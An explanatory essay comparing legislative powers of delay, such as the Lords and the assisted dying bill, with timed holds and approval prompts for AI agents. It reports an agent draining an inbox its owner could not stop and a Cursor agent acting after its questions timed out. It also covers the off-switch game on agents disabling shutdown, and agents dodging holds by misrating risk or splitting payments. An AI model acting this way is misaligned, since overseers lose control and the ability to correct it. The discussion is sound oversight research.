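# Can the power to delay restrain fast autonomous decision-makers?

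## What a power to delay is and when it can matter

A power to delay is a right to postpone another party's decision for a limited time, but not to forbid it. For example, some upper houses of parliament can delay a bill but not block it. Some purchases and company mergers have a waiting period, a fixed time that must pass between the request and the action. Stock exchanges pause trading after a large price move (a trading halt). Some blockchain programs contain a time lock, code that makes an approved change wait before it takes effect. Developers now build similar timed holds into AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things like run code, send messages or move money.

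A power to delay may do a good deal to restrain a parliament, but it is much less obvious that it can restrain software at all, because software can act so much faster. An upper house that holds up a bill for a year gives the bill's opponents a year of hearings and lobbying, and votes can shift in that time. The House of Commons passed an assisted dying bill in 2025 that stalled in the Lords, then rejected a near-identical one in September 2026, according to *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (Associated Press, 2026). An AI agent with access to an email account can empty it in minutes. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a Meta safety researcher whose agent began doing this and who could not stop it from her phone.

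### Delays, vetoes, prompts and interruptions

The holder of an absolute veto can stop a decision for good. *Presidential Veto Powers* (Bulmer, 2017), a guide for constitution writers, gives Chile's 1833 constitution as an example and notes that democracies rarely allow such a veto on policy grounds. More often the legislature can override the president with a supermajority, typically two thirds, but a veto of this kind still often blocks the bill. Between Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and the end of Barack Obama's first term, US presidents vetoed 173 bills, and Congress overrode 16 of the vetoes.

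A suspensive veto is a power to delay a law, which the legislature can end by passing the law again, usually by simple majority. ConstitutionNet's *Suspensive Veto* notes that the president may gain only time, because the majority that passed the law can also overrule the veto. Bulmer uses the term slightly differently, for a veto that nobody can override until a set period has run out. In Ecuador, his example, the president's veto holds for a year, and the legislature then needs two thirds to pass the bill anyway. Ecuador's president therefore has both a year's delay and a supermajority veto, and the supermajority requirement, rather than the delay, blocks any bill that fails for lack of two thirds.

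People who supervise AI agents mostly have tools other than a power to delay. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. In an interruption, a person halts an agent that is already working. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) places these tools at levels four and five of its five-level scale. At level four the user is an approver, whom the agent consults when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or comes to an action that requires consent. At level five the user is an observer, who can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch, and who has to notice without a prompt that something is wrong.

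An approval prompt with no time limit is a veto. If the agent waits until somebody answers, a person can block the action by refusing or by not responding. Bulmer describes the same effect in constitutions that set no time limit and allow no override, such as Austria's, where no bill can become law without the president's approval. The prompt becomes a power to delay only if the action proceeds when nobody answers. An overseer who responds in time may still be able to refuse, but if the overseer is absent, the prompt only delays the action.

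Engineers distinguished between requiring human approval and allowing a human veto long before there were AI agents. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints the scale and criticises it for treating human control and automation as a trade-off along one dimension. At one level the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At the next it gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, applies the same two levels, also adjacent, to the choice of targets. If the human doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at the first level and goes ahead at the second.

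### The design choices

Delays differ in what starts them. A waiting period starts automatically, so nobody needs to be suspicious, but harmless actions have to wait too. A hold that the overseer must request delays fewer harmless actions, but it depends on the overseer noticing a problem. AI agents can also be given what *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls an escalation trigger: the agent runs alone until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, then halts and asks for human input. The trigger is only as reliable as the method used to detect those signals.

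The length of the delay also matters. Bulmer finds that presidents commonly have between 10 days (Costa Rica, the United States) and 30 days (Ecuador) to decide on a veto, and that Finland's three months are exceptional. Under the French constitution of 1791, Louis XVI's suspensive veto would have taken the legislature four to six years to overcome, though the monarchy ended in 1792. A delay of several years works as a veto on anything that loses its value with time. At the other extreme, Cognition's coding agent, Devin, gives users thirty seconds to respond to a plan before it proceeds, according to the company's documentation.

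Those thirty seconds also illustrate the default at expiry, which is whether the action proceeds or lapses if nobody acts before the delay ends. Constitutions differ on this default. In Argentina a bill that the president does not return within ten working days counts as approved. In the United States an unsigned bill becomes law after ten days, but it lapses if Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return. Benin treats the president's silence as a veto, which the legislature can override.

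Software designers disagree in much the same way. Devin proceeds if no one answers. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that checks agents' actions as they run, requires deferred actions to be refused by default and forbids letting them through on a timeout. Under *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, an unanswered request ends in termination or a hold, and the organisation decides the details. An agent can also proceed without an answer by accident. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a bug report about the code editor Cursor, a user reported that the agent's questions timed out in a planning mode and that it then built the plan anyway and tried to push changes to a database.

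If an action goes ahead when the overseer doesn't respond, an overseer who wasn't paying attention is treated as having consented. Letting the action lapse instead is safer for any single action, but it stalls the agent whenever the overseer is asleep. A company that keeps losing work this way has a reason to require approval for fewer actions.

That list concerns exceptions, which most delaying powers have. Singapore's president can veto only a narrow range of bills. Benin's president ordinarily has 15 days to consider a bill, but only five if the legislature declares it urgent, so the legislature can shorten the time available for a veto meant to check it. AI agents raise a similar problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes allowing low-risk reading with logging, having a server check medium-risk operations, and requiring the owner's fresh approval for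 external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. If the agent sorts its own actions into those tiers, it can bypass the delay by misjudging an action's risk, without breaking any rule.

The last choice is who, if anyone, holds a stopping power, which is a right or technical ability to prevent an action altogether. It may belong to the party that can delay or to someone that party can alert. For example, Ireland's president can refer a bill to the Supreme Court but cannot use the referral alone to stop it. The court can stop the bill by ruling it unconstitutional.

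### Three ways a delay can work

The simplest possibility is that a delay leads the decision-maker to reconsider. Bulmer thinks a weak veto is mainly symbolic against a united and resolute majority, but can be decisive against an uncertain or divided one, because it gives legislators a chance to realign or to change their minds without losing face.

A power to delay can also lead the decision-maker to make concessions to save time. A government with a crowded calendar may accept an amendment rather than wait. The threat alone can be enough. Bulmer cites work on presidential vetoes which finds that a credible threat moderates bills before anyone uses the veto. A threat can also backfire, since a majority may pass a doomed bill in an election year just to make the president veto it in public. A power only to delay gives less leverage than a veto that takes two thirds to override, because the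 other side will concede only as much as avoiding the wait is worth to it. Still, in Estonia in 1993 President Lennart Meri obtained amendments to a law on aliens with a veto that a simple majority could have overridden. It is hard to tell from the outcome alone whether the legislators were persuaded or wanted to save time.

In the remaining route, an outsider uses the delay to investigate and then uses a power to stop the decision, as the Irish court can, even if the decision-maker has not changed its mind.

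These routes do not carry over equally well to AI agents. Legislators spend a year of delay meeting constituents, reading the newspapers and facing elections. An agent that pauses for thirty seconds and resumes with the same instructions and information has little reason to choose differently, unless somebody gives it something new during the pause. Waiting also has no obvious downside for the agent, though it does for the company that runs it. So the effect of a delay probably depends mostly on whether an outsider with the power to stop the agent can do anything useful in that time.

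### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

A delay changes what happens only if the overseer learns of the action in time, understands it, and can change it (by persuasion, bargaining or a stopping power) before the harm becomes irreversible. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable losses once it has run. An upper house that studies a bill for a year meets the first two conditions, but it can't change the outcome if it has no influence over anyone who votes on the bill.

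Much of the recent writing on agents includes parts of this list. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human "in the loop" has no meaningful control if that person receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that an agent that asks only after an irreversible action offers "notification rather than control". *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, also links understanding with influence. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

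Oversight is meaningful when all four conditions hold for the actions that matter, so that a different judgement by the overseer would have led to a different outcome. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar idea from the philosophy of automated systems, called meaningful human control, which has two requirements. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. The second, tracing, is that at least one person in the chain of design or operation understands what the system can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

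Baum and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can brake, merge and yield correctly at every moment and still fail to follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. An overseer who approves actions one at a time could likewise approve a hundred sensible steps without noticing where they lead.

### Why agents strain the conditions

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that independently take actions to pursue complex goals over time, with limited or intermittent human oversight. Even limited oversight is awkward, because people deploy agents so that they don't have to watch them. Speed makes oversight harder, since agents can act faster than any person can follow, and several may be acting on each other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every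 action in a long chain and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

When an agent takes many actions, its overseer has trouble understanding what it is doing. Baum and colleagues imagine a secretary agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she reviews each action, she is back to making every decision herself, which defeats the purpose of having the agent. If she reviews only the overall pattern, she may notice harm only after it has happened. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar problem with approval prompts. Too many lead people to approve mechanically, while too few arrive after an irreversible step. The paper calls the right balance an unresolved research question.

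The power to stop a system does not give people the understanding they need to use that power well. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* reject giving operators only a short time to veto an attack, because it reinforces automation bias, the habit of trusting the computer's answer and not looking for contrary evidence. They also reject relying on operators' approval before an attack. They cite an experiment with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. The problem may also get worse with use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that working with agents wears down the situation awareness, judgement and skill needed to oversee them.

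Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to intervene or press a stop button, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will always let them change the action before the harm is final. For an automatic kill switch, someone has to specify the triggering events in advance, which is hard to do when the agent may face novel situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and after an irreversible action there may not be one. This is the best argument for putting the delay before the action.

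Baum and colleagues would move much of the human's work earlier still. Before the agent starts, the person responsible for it writes down rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions, and revises them after inspecting what the agent did. A human can still intervene during the work, on terms fixed beforehand. This requires much less of the overseer's attention, but the escalation conditions have the weakness that Gardhouse and colleagues find in kill switches, since somebody has to think of the trigger first. For harms that nobody foresaw, the cruder option is to hold all actions of certain kinds, such as deletions and payments, whether or not they look suspicious.

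## Models of what a delay is worth

Holding every payment and deletion causes a lot of needless delay, because most of them are harmless and somebody is waiting for them. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out when the benefits of waiting outweigh the losses.

### Option value

The idea comes from two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a proposed ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Planners who wait a year can still build the road, but once they build it, they can't get the forest back.

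*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument with two periods. A planner decides now whether to build a road through a forest. If she doesn't build, she decides again in the second period, after learning what the forest is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that the road yields 10 in the first period and 60 in the second. The standing forest yields nothing in the first period and either 0 or 100 in the second, with equal chances.

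Building now is worth 70. A planner who replaces the unknown value of the forest with its average, 50, expects to prefer the road in the second period anyway. She therefore values waiting at 60 and builds now. But a planner who waits and learns will build only if the forest turns out to be worth 0, and will otherwise keep a forest worth 100. On average she gets 80, so she should wait. The option value is the difference between 80 and 60, which is what she gains by choosing after she learns and not before. In Fisher's notation, where B is the second-period benefit of preserving (0) or developing (1) and θ is the unknown, it is

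E[max{B(0,θ), B(1,θ)}] − max{E[B(0,θ)], E[B(1,θ)]}

The value of learning more before deciding is never negative, because picking the better option in each case yields, on average, at least as much as always picking the option with the higher average. Fisher concedes that generations of analysts, himself included, used the averages anyway. Henry proved that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

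The option value disappears if the planner learns nothing before the second period, or if what she learns cannot change her choice. If the forest could be worth 50 at most, she would build the road whatever she found out. The OECD lists the conditions for option value as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the same reasoning to firms, which should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information. In the example, deferring costs 10 and the information is worth 20, so the planner should wait. If the road yielded 25 in the first period, she should build at once.

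The planner in Fisher's model learns as time passes and also makes the decision. An overseer with the power to delay usually has to investigate to learn more, and someone else makes the decision.

The result is also strongest for all-or-nothing choices, such as deleting a database, and it often fails when the decision-maker can choose how much to do. For example, an agent with ten thousand emails to send could send fifty first, and its owner might learn more from the replies than from a pause.

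### The net value of holding one action

A simple model, offered as an illustration with invented figures, applies this reasoning to an AI agent's action. The net value of holding the action for t hours is

V(t) = q·L·S·D(t) − k·t

Here q is the chance that the action is harmful, and L is the irreparable part of the loss if it is. S is the chance that a finding of harm stops the action, and k is the loss from each hour's wait. D(t) is the chance that a reviewer finds the harm within t hours if there is any. The model sets D(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ), so the reviewer finds 63% of harms in the first τ hours and fewer in each τ hours after that.

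Take q = 0.01, L = $10,000, S = 0.8, τ = 0.5 hours and k = $20. The most a hold could save, on average, is 0.01 × $10,000 × 0.8 = $80. At the start, review saves money at a rate of $160 an hour against a cost of $20, so it pays to keep holding. The rate of saving falls as the reviewer runs out of things to find, and it reaches $20 after about 1.04 hours. By then the reviewer has had an 87.5% chance of finding any harm. The hold has saved $70 on average and cost $21, so it is worth about $49. More generally, the best hold is

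t* = τ·ln(qLS / kτ)

as long as qLS is larger than kτ. Otherwise the best hold is zero.

With these figures, a hold of thirty seconds, which is what Devin's users get, would catch less than 2% of harms and be worth a little over a dollar. Both results depend heavily on τ. A reviewer might spot a command to delete the wrong folder in five seconds but need a day to find a subtle error in a contract.

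The best length grows much more slowly than the loss. If the loss L rises from $10,000 to $1 million, the hold becomes worth about $7,900, but the best length rises only from 1.04 hours to 3.34, because after three hours the reviewer has found nearly everything she will ever find.

Now suppose that agents propose 600 actions an hour and reviewers can check only 60. If every action waits but only a tenth are reviewed, the most a hold can save falls from $80 to $8 per action, while waiting still costs $20 per action per hour. Even at the start of the hold, review saves only $16 per action per hour, so a hold of any length loses money. A company that kept the old hold of 1.04 hours would lose about $14 per action, or roughly $8,300 an hour.

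The break-even point comes when reviewers see one action in eight, which for these reviewers happens when the agents take 480 actions an hour. A company could pass that point just by running more agents, even if each action is as dangerous as before and the reviewers are just as good.

The company would do better to hold only the actions that somebody will review. If it picks 60 at random, each hold is again worth $49, but the other 540 actions run unchecked, and the reviewers stop on average 0.42 of the six harmful actions that the agents propose each hour. If a filter puts half of the harmful actions among the 60, q for those 60 rises to 0.05, the best hold lengthens to 1.84 hours, and the reviewers stop 2.3 harmful actions an hour. In this model, a good filter helps the company far more than fine-tuning the length of the hold, at least while the agent cannot influence how the filter rates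 its actions.

If S = 0, the first term vanishes and V(t) = −k·t, so every delay is a loss, and a longer delay is a bigger loss, however good the reviewers are. Even when S is above zero, with the original figures it has to exceed 0.1 before any delay is worthwhile, so a reviewer whose warnings stop the action only one time in ten gains nothing by holding it.

### Bargaining with someone who is in a hurry

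The House of Lords has won concessions by delaying bills it could not stop, even though this formula implies that such delays should achieve nothing. The formula adds up everyone's losses from the wait, regardless of who bears them. Who bears them matters a great deal in a negotiation, because a government that loses by waiting may give something up to avoid it.

*The outcomes of intercameral bargaining*, a chapter of Tsebelis and Money's *Bicameralism* (1997), develops this idea for parliaments with two houses. In many of them a bill shuttles between the houses until they agree or a rule ends the process. The French call this the *navette*. In France the government can eventually ask the National Assembly to decide alone, so the Senate can usually only delay. The 1995 article *Bicameral Negotiations* treats the shuttle as a version of Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining game, in which two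 players take turns proposing how to divide a dollar. Each player has a discount factor, δ, the fraction of a deal's value that remains if the deal comes one round later. A patient player has a δ close to 1.

One round is enough to show the logic. Suppose that a bill is worth 100 to the government if it passes now and 100δ if it passes after the delay. The government gains by accepting an amendment if the amendment costs it less than the wait does, that is, if

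c < (1 − δ) × 100

where c is the cost of the amendment. At δ = 0.9 the Senate can extract a concession worth up to 10. At δ = 0.6, perhaps because an election is near, it can extract up to 40. At δ = 1 the government can wait for free and has no reason to concede anything. The largest possible concession is therefore proportional to the government's impatience, 1 − δ. How much of it the Senate gets depends also on the senators' own impatience and on the procedure, including which house starts and how many rounds the rules allow.

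In the full-information version of this game, the houses settle immediately because each can work out what the other will accept. Long negotiations come from uncertainty, and Tsebelis and Money predict more rounds when one house does not know how impatient the other is. The number of delays is therefore a poor measure of a house's influence. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) shows the same for the number of presidential vetoes.

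The evidence for the impatience account is suggestive but fairly thin. *Bicameral Negotiations* reports that French data from 1959 to 1986 fit the model. It uses the make-up of the National Assembly's majority as a proxy for impatience, but acknowledges that a house's impatience may vary from bill to bill. *The process of intercameral bargaining* (Tsebelis and Money, 1997) follows six French laws passed between 1971 and 1981 and traces impatience to crises, legislators' wish to look efficient, and fear that supporters will defect. The Senate won many concessions on a 1974 reform of state broadcasting, which went through in ten days, but did not get what it wanted on a 1973 bill about commerce and crafts. According to Wikisum's *Tsebelis and Money*, a set of anonymous student notes on the book, Tsebelis and Money accept that they have too few cases to show cause and effect.

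A theoretical model by Primo, described by Cameron and McCarty, points the other way. Congress makes repeated offers to a president who can veto each one, and patience makes no difference. If the president prefers the status quo to a bill for one year, he also prefers it for ten, so Congress gains nothing by improving its offer. The results probably differ because only Congress makes offers in Primo's model, whereas French senators can send back an amended text and so turn the other side's impatience into something they want. An overseer who can only delay a decision may therefore get less from the same delay than one who can offer to lift it in exchange for a change.

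Fong and Krehbiel (2018), in *Limited Obstruction*, find that delay also gives an opponent leverage because time spent on one bill is not available for others. In their model, a majority can pass any bill it likes, and an opponent can only increase the time a bill takes from one unit to two. Suppose the majority has two units of time and wants to pass three bills, A, B and C, worth 10, 8 and 6 to it. Without obstruction, it passes A and B. If the opponent hates A and threatens to slow it down, the majority can pass either A alone, worth 10, or B and C, worth 14. It therefore drops A, even though the opponent could not have blocked it. With four units of time, the majority could pass all three bills even if A were slowed, so the threat would have no effect.

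Fong and Krehbiel's main example is the US Senate in 2009 and 2010, when the Affordable Care Act took more than a month of floor time even though Democrats had the votes to end debate. Their basic model assumes that the opponent can commit to carrying out its threats. They relax this assumption in an appendix and find that the opponent then has a strong reason to look for ways to make its threats credible.

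An AI agent rarely has this problem. It can usually start other tasks while one action waits, so a hold on one payment doesn't force it to give up another. An overseer could still bargain with the company that runs the agent, for instance by offering shorter holds in return for narrower permissions. They would make that bargain when the rules are written, probably weeks before any particular action.

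### The off-switch game

The models so far assume that the decision-maker waits when told to. A government does this because the law requires it, but an agent with enough access to a computer may be able to bypass the hold. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He was answering the argument that a machine would resist being switched off only if somebody programmed it to protect itself.

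*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models when an agent would have a reason to let a person stop it. A robot can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure whether the action has positive or negative value for her.

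If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other choices. She will allow a good action, and if she stops a bad one, the robot is better off by its own standard. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. The argument is close to the one about the forest, since the person's decision is information that arrives before the irreversible step.

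People make mistakes, though, which makes waiting for their judgment less valuable. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot thinks it has a 60% chance of being good. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 6. Waiting for a person who is wrong 20% of the time is worth 4, and at an error rate of 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer if the person is wrong less often than the robot is. A robot that is 95% sure should therefore defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time.

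Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

where π is the probability that the person allows an action of a given value, π′ is how fast that probability rises with the value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track what is good for her. The second is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random, as if lightning had struck the switch. If the person's decisions don't track the action's value at all, the first term is zero and the robot has no positive reason to wait. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

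Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that designing an agent to have more doubt than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. An overconfident agent, however, is hard to correct.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the formula's convenient assumptions about beliefs and errors unrealistic, and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates her preferences and the robot estimates her utilities from them. The robot still never disables the switch with a fully rational person, but when her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. So the central result holds in both versions, although in the second,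 uncertainty may not be enough to stop the robot from disabling the switch.

A more serious objection is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the original game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. They also model a single decision, whereas real agents face the same overseers repeatedly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves the repeated case for later work.

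The game also assumes that the agent already wants what is best for the person, which is a large part of what a worried overseer would like to establish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reply that their agent doesn't need to know what is best, only to treat the person's decision as evidence about it. But an agent with a fixed goal of its own would not treat being stopped as useful information, so the theorem gives no reassurance about such an agent. An overseer who cannot tell which kind of agent she has needs a hold that the agent is technically unable to bypass.

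The game also attaches no penalty to waiting. If waiting reduces the payoff by 2 in the example above, the robot that is 60% sure should defer only to a person who errs less than 20% of the time, half the earlier limit. An agent that values speed highly therefore has less reason to ask, even when it is just as unsure.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to a warning after many false alarms. In the worked example, 99 of every 100 held actions are harmless, so a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time. τ is fixed in the formula, but a bored reviewer takes longer to find anything. If τ rises from half an hour to four hours, the best hold drops to zero. In the off-switch game, if a person approves every request, the agent gets the same result by asking as by acting alone, so even a tiny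 loss from waiting makes asking not worthwhile. Experiments are needed to measure how often real people catch a harmful action.

The models also assume that nobody tries to get around the delay. Garwe, Engst and colleagues (2022) argue in *Temporal Strategies* that governments do something similar, speeding up or slowing down their bills in the first chamber when they expect the majority in the second to change. Under the hold formula with the original figures, no hold is worthwhile for an action that could lose less than $1,250. An agent that split a $10,000 payment into ten payments of $1,000 would therefore escape the hold entirely, even if it split the payment for innocent reasons. To prevent this, the company would have to add up related actions before deciding which ones to hold.

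Finally, a delay can itself do harm. The cost k covers an ordinary hour of waiting, but some actions are urgent, such as blocking an intruder or cancelling a mistaken order. Suppose that one held action in a hundred is urgent and that each hour of delay to it loses $10,000. That adds $100 to the average hourly cost, and the best hold shrinks from just over an hour to under nine minutes and is worth less than $3. The formula also assigns no cost to stopping a harmless action, though there usually is one. An overseer who can identify the urgent actions should exempt them, as long as the agent doesn't decide which ones they are.

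## Legislatures whose objectors can only delay

The UK Parliament also largely exempts some decisions from delay. The House of Lords, an unelected chamber whose members mostly serve for life, can hold up most bills from the elected House of Commons for about a year. It can hold up a money bill, which deals only with taxes or public spending, for just a month. The Speaker of the House of Commons, an officer of the chamber being delayed, certifies which bills are money bills.

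### The Parliament Acts

Until 1911 the Lords could veto any bill. By convention they left taxes and spending alone, but in 1909 they blocked the Liberal government's "People's Budget", and the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* traces the Parliament Act 1911 to that dispute. The Act replaced the veto with a power to delay. The Commons could make a bill law without the Lords by passing it in three successive sessions (usually about a year each) over at least two years. The Lords accepted this only after the government threatened to have the King appoint enough new peers to outvote them.

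The Parliament Act 1949 reduced the requirement to two sessions and one year. The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), a guide to the procedure, gives the current steps:

1. The Commons passes a bill and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the session ends.
2. The Lords vote it down, insist on amendments that the Commons refuses, or fail to finish with it.
3. The Commons passes the identical bill in the next session, at least a year after its first vote on the principle (the second reading).
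4. The Lords receive the bill at least a month before that session ends, and again do not pass it.
5. The Speaker certifies that the Commons has met the conditions, and the bill goes to the monarch for assent unless the Commons decides otherwise.

The year starts before the Lords receive the bill, so the bill spends part of it in the Commons. The last month in the Lords brings the whole process to at least 13 months.

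The identical-bill rule stops a government from using the procedure for a text that the Lords have never seen. It also makes mistakes hard to fix. MPs may update dates and include changes that the Lords made in the first session, but otherwise they can only send the Lords a separate list of "suggested amendments", which become law if the Lords agree to them. England and Fox (2026), in *The assisted dying bill*, count two occasions when the Commons formally proposed such amendments, and the Lords have never accepted one.

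The procedure does not cover bills that start in the Lords or bills to extend a parliament beyond five years. The Lords can still veto both.

The House of Lords could delay a bill that reduced its power of delay, but could not block it. The Labour government elected in 1945 expected the Lords to reject its bill to nationalise iron and steel, and a two-year delay might have outlasted the parliament. So the government used the procedure in the Parliament Act 1911 to pass a separate bill shortening the delay that Act had created. The procedure required three sessions, and to get through them faster the government held an extra one from 14 September to 25 October 1948. The Lords rejected the bill to shorten the delay three times, and it became law on 16 December 1949, about two years after the Commons first voted on it. The dates are from the House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949*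 (2005).

Party leaders tried to find a compromise in early 1948 and came within roughly three months of each other on the length of the delay, but they disagreed about who was supposed to use it. Labour wanted to give the Commons time to think again, while the Conservatives wanted to give voters time to learn about the issue and form an opinion, which takes longer. The Lords did gain something in the end, because the government agreed not to appoint the new steel corporation until after the next general election. After that compromise, the government never needed the shorter delay for the steel bill.

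Supporters of fox hunting challenged the 1949 Act in court after the government used it to ban hunting with dogs. They argued that the 1911 Act had delegated a limited power to the Commons and that a delegate cannot enlarge its own power. Nine judges unanimously rejected the claim in 2005. Lord Bingham said the 1911 Act covered "any public Bill" apart from a few listed exceptions, and that Parliament had voted down almost every attempt to add more. He thought the Commons could use the procedure to delete the exception for bills that extend a parliament, and then extend its own life. Lord Nicholls and Lord Hope disagreed, because the Commons would then be getting around the exception in two steps.

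### The assisted dying bill

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live get help to end their lives if two doctors and an expert panel approved. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP, introduced it in October 2024 as a private member's bill, meaning one that does not come from the government. The government stayed neutral and MPs voted as they wished. They backed the bill by 330 to 275 at second reading in November 2024, and by 314 to 291 in the final Commons vote on 20 June 2025.

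The Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* describes the bill's progress through the Lords. Peers debated the principle for two days in September 2025, set up a select committee to take evidence, and began going through the text on 14 November. They tabled more than 1,200 amendments and added sitting days, but after 14 days of debate they had not finished when the session ended in April 2026.

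Parliament can carry a government bill over into the next session, but an unfinished private member's bill lapses when the session ends. The bill fell under this rule, without the Lords voting to reject it. The rule did more to stop the bill than the one-year delay, which had formally run out in November 2025, a year after the first Commons vote.

Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, then reintroduced the text that the Commons had passed. Supporters hoped to use the Parliament Act if the Lords stalled again, although no one had ever used it for a private member's bill. The Commons itself rejected the bill by 286 to 270 on 11 September 2026, so they never had the chance.

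Between the two Commons votes, the number of votes for the bill fell by 44 and the number against fell by five. Nugent (2026) says in *UK End of Life Bill falls*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, that more than fifty Labour MPs did not vote, compared with around twenty on each earlier occasion. But some MPs changed sides. The Associated Press reported that Janet Daby, who had previously backed the bill, said she had never been entirely comfortable with that position and had been having nightmares about death.

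Much else had changed in those 15 months. Keir Starmer had voted for the bill as prime minister, but his successor, Andy Burnham, did not vote, saying he didn't want to influence the debate unduly. The Scottish Parliament had rejected a similar bill in March. MPs had also heard months of criticism from peers, and medical colleges had raised concerns about safeguards for people with mental illness.

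The delay clearly mattered, because MPs would not have voted on the bill's principle again if the Lords had passed it in the spring. It is much less clear that the delay changed anyone's mind. Nine MPs switching sides would have reversed the result, so the debate in the Lords, the new prime minister or the Scottish vote could each have been enough. We cannot separate their effects from a single case, because nobody can observe how the same MPs would have voted in September 2026 without the arguments from the Lords.

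The identical-bill rule makes the vote even harder to interpret. Lord Falconer, who sponsored the bill in the Lords, had tabled 77 amendments to improve it. MPs who wanted to keep the Parliament Act available had to vote for the June 2025 text without them. England (2026), in *Must MPs choose between improving the assisted dying bill*, pointed out before the vote that MPs could send improvements to the Lords as suggested amendments, but only if the government found time. An MP who stayed away may have had doubts about assisted dying or just not wanted to vote for an old draft.

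People still disagree about whether the Lords were scrutinising the bill or obstructing it. The Associated Press described the bill as "effectively filibustered". The International Bar Association's *Rule of law* mentions a motion in which MPs said that filibuster tactics would strengthen the case for abolishing the Lords. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and prominent opponent of the bill, rejected the accusation of obstruction on a Hansard Society podcast. He argued that the bill lacked adequate safeguards and should never have been a private member's bill. Care Not Killing's *The right to throw out this bill*, a campaign page against the bill, quotes the Lords Constitution Committee, which thought close scrutiny particularly important for a private member's bill on a moral question.

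Falconer's 77 amendments are good evidence that the bill needed work. But the Lords agreed to only three amendments in the whole session and did not vote on many of the disputed points. Peers who mainly wanted to improve the bill would have had reason to settle more of them.

### What happens after the Lords defeat the government

A government defeat is a vote that the government loses, usually on an amendment to one of its bills. The Commons can reject the amendment and send the bill back to the Lords. People at Westminster call the back-and-forth that follows ping-pong (Public Law for Everyone, *Would it be constitutionally improper for the House of Lords to block*, 2025).

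In *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords*, Russell and Sciara (2008) sorted 274 government defeats in the House of Lords from 1999 to 2006 by how much of the Lords' position the government and the Commons accepted. They left out repeat defeats on the same point as a bill passed back and forth between the Houses. Russell (2010) reports in *A Stronger Second Chamber?* that the Lords got all or most of what they wanted in 110 cases (40%), very minor concessions in 17%, and nothing in 42%.

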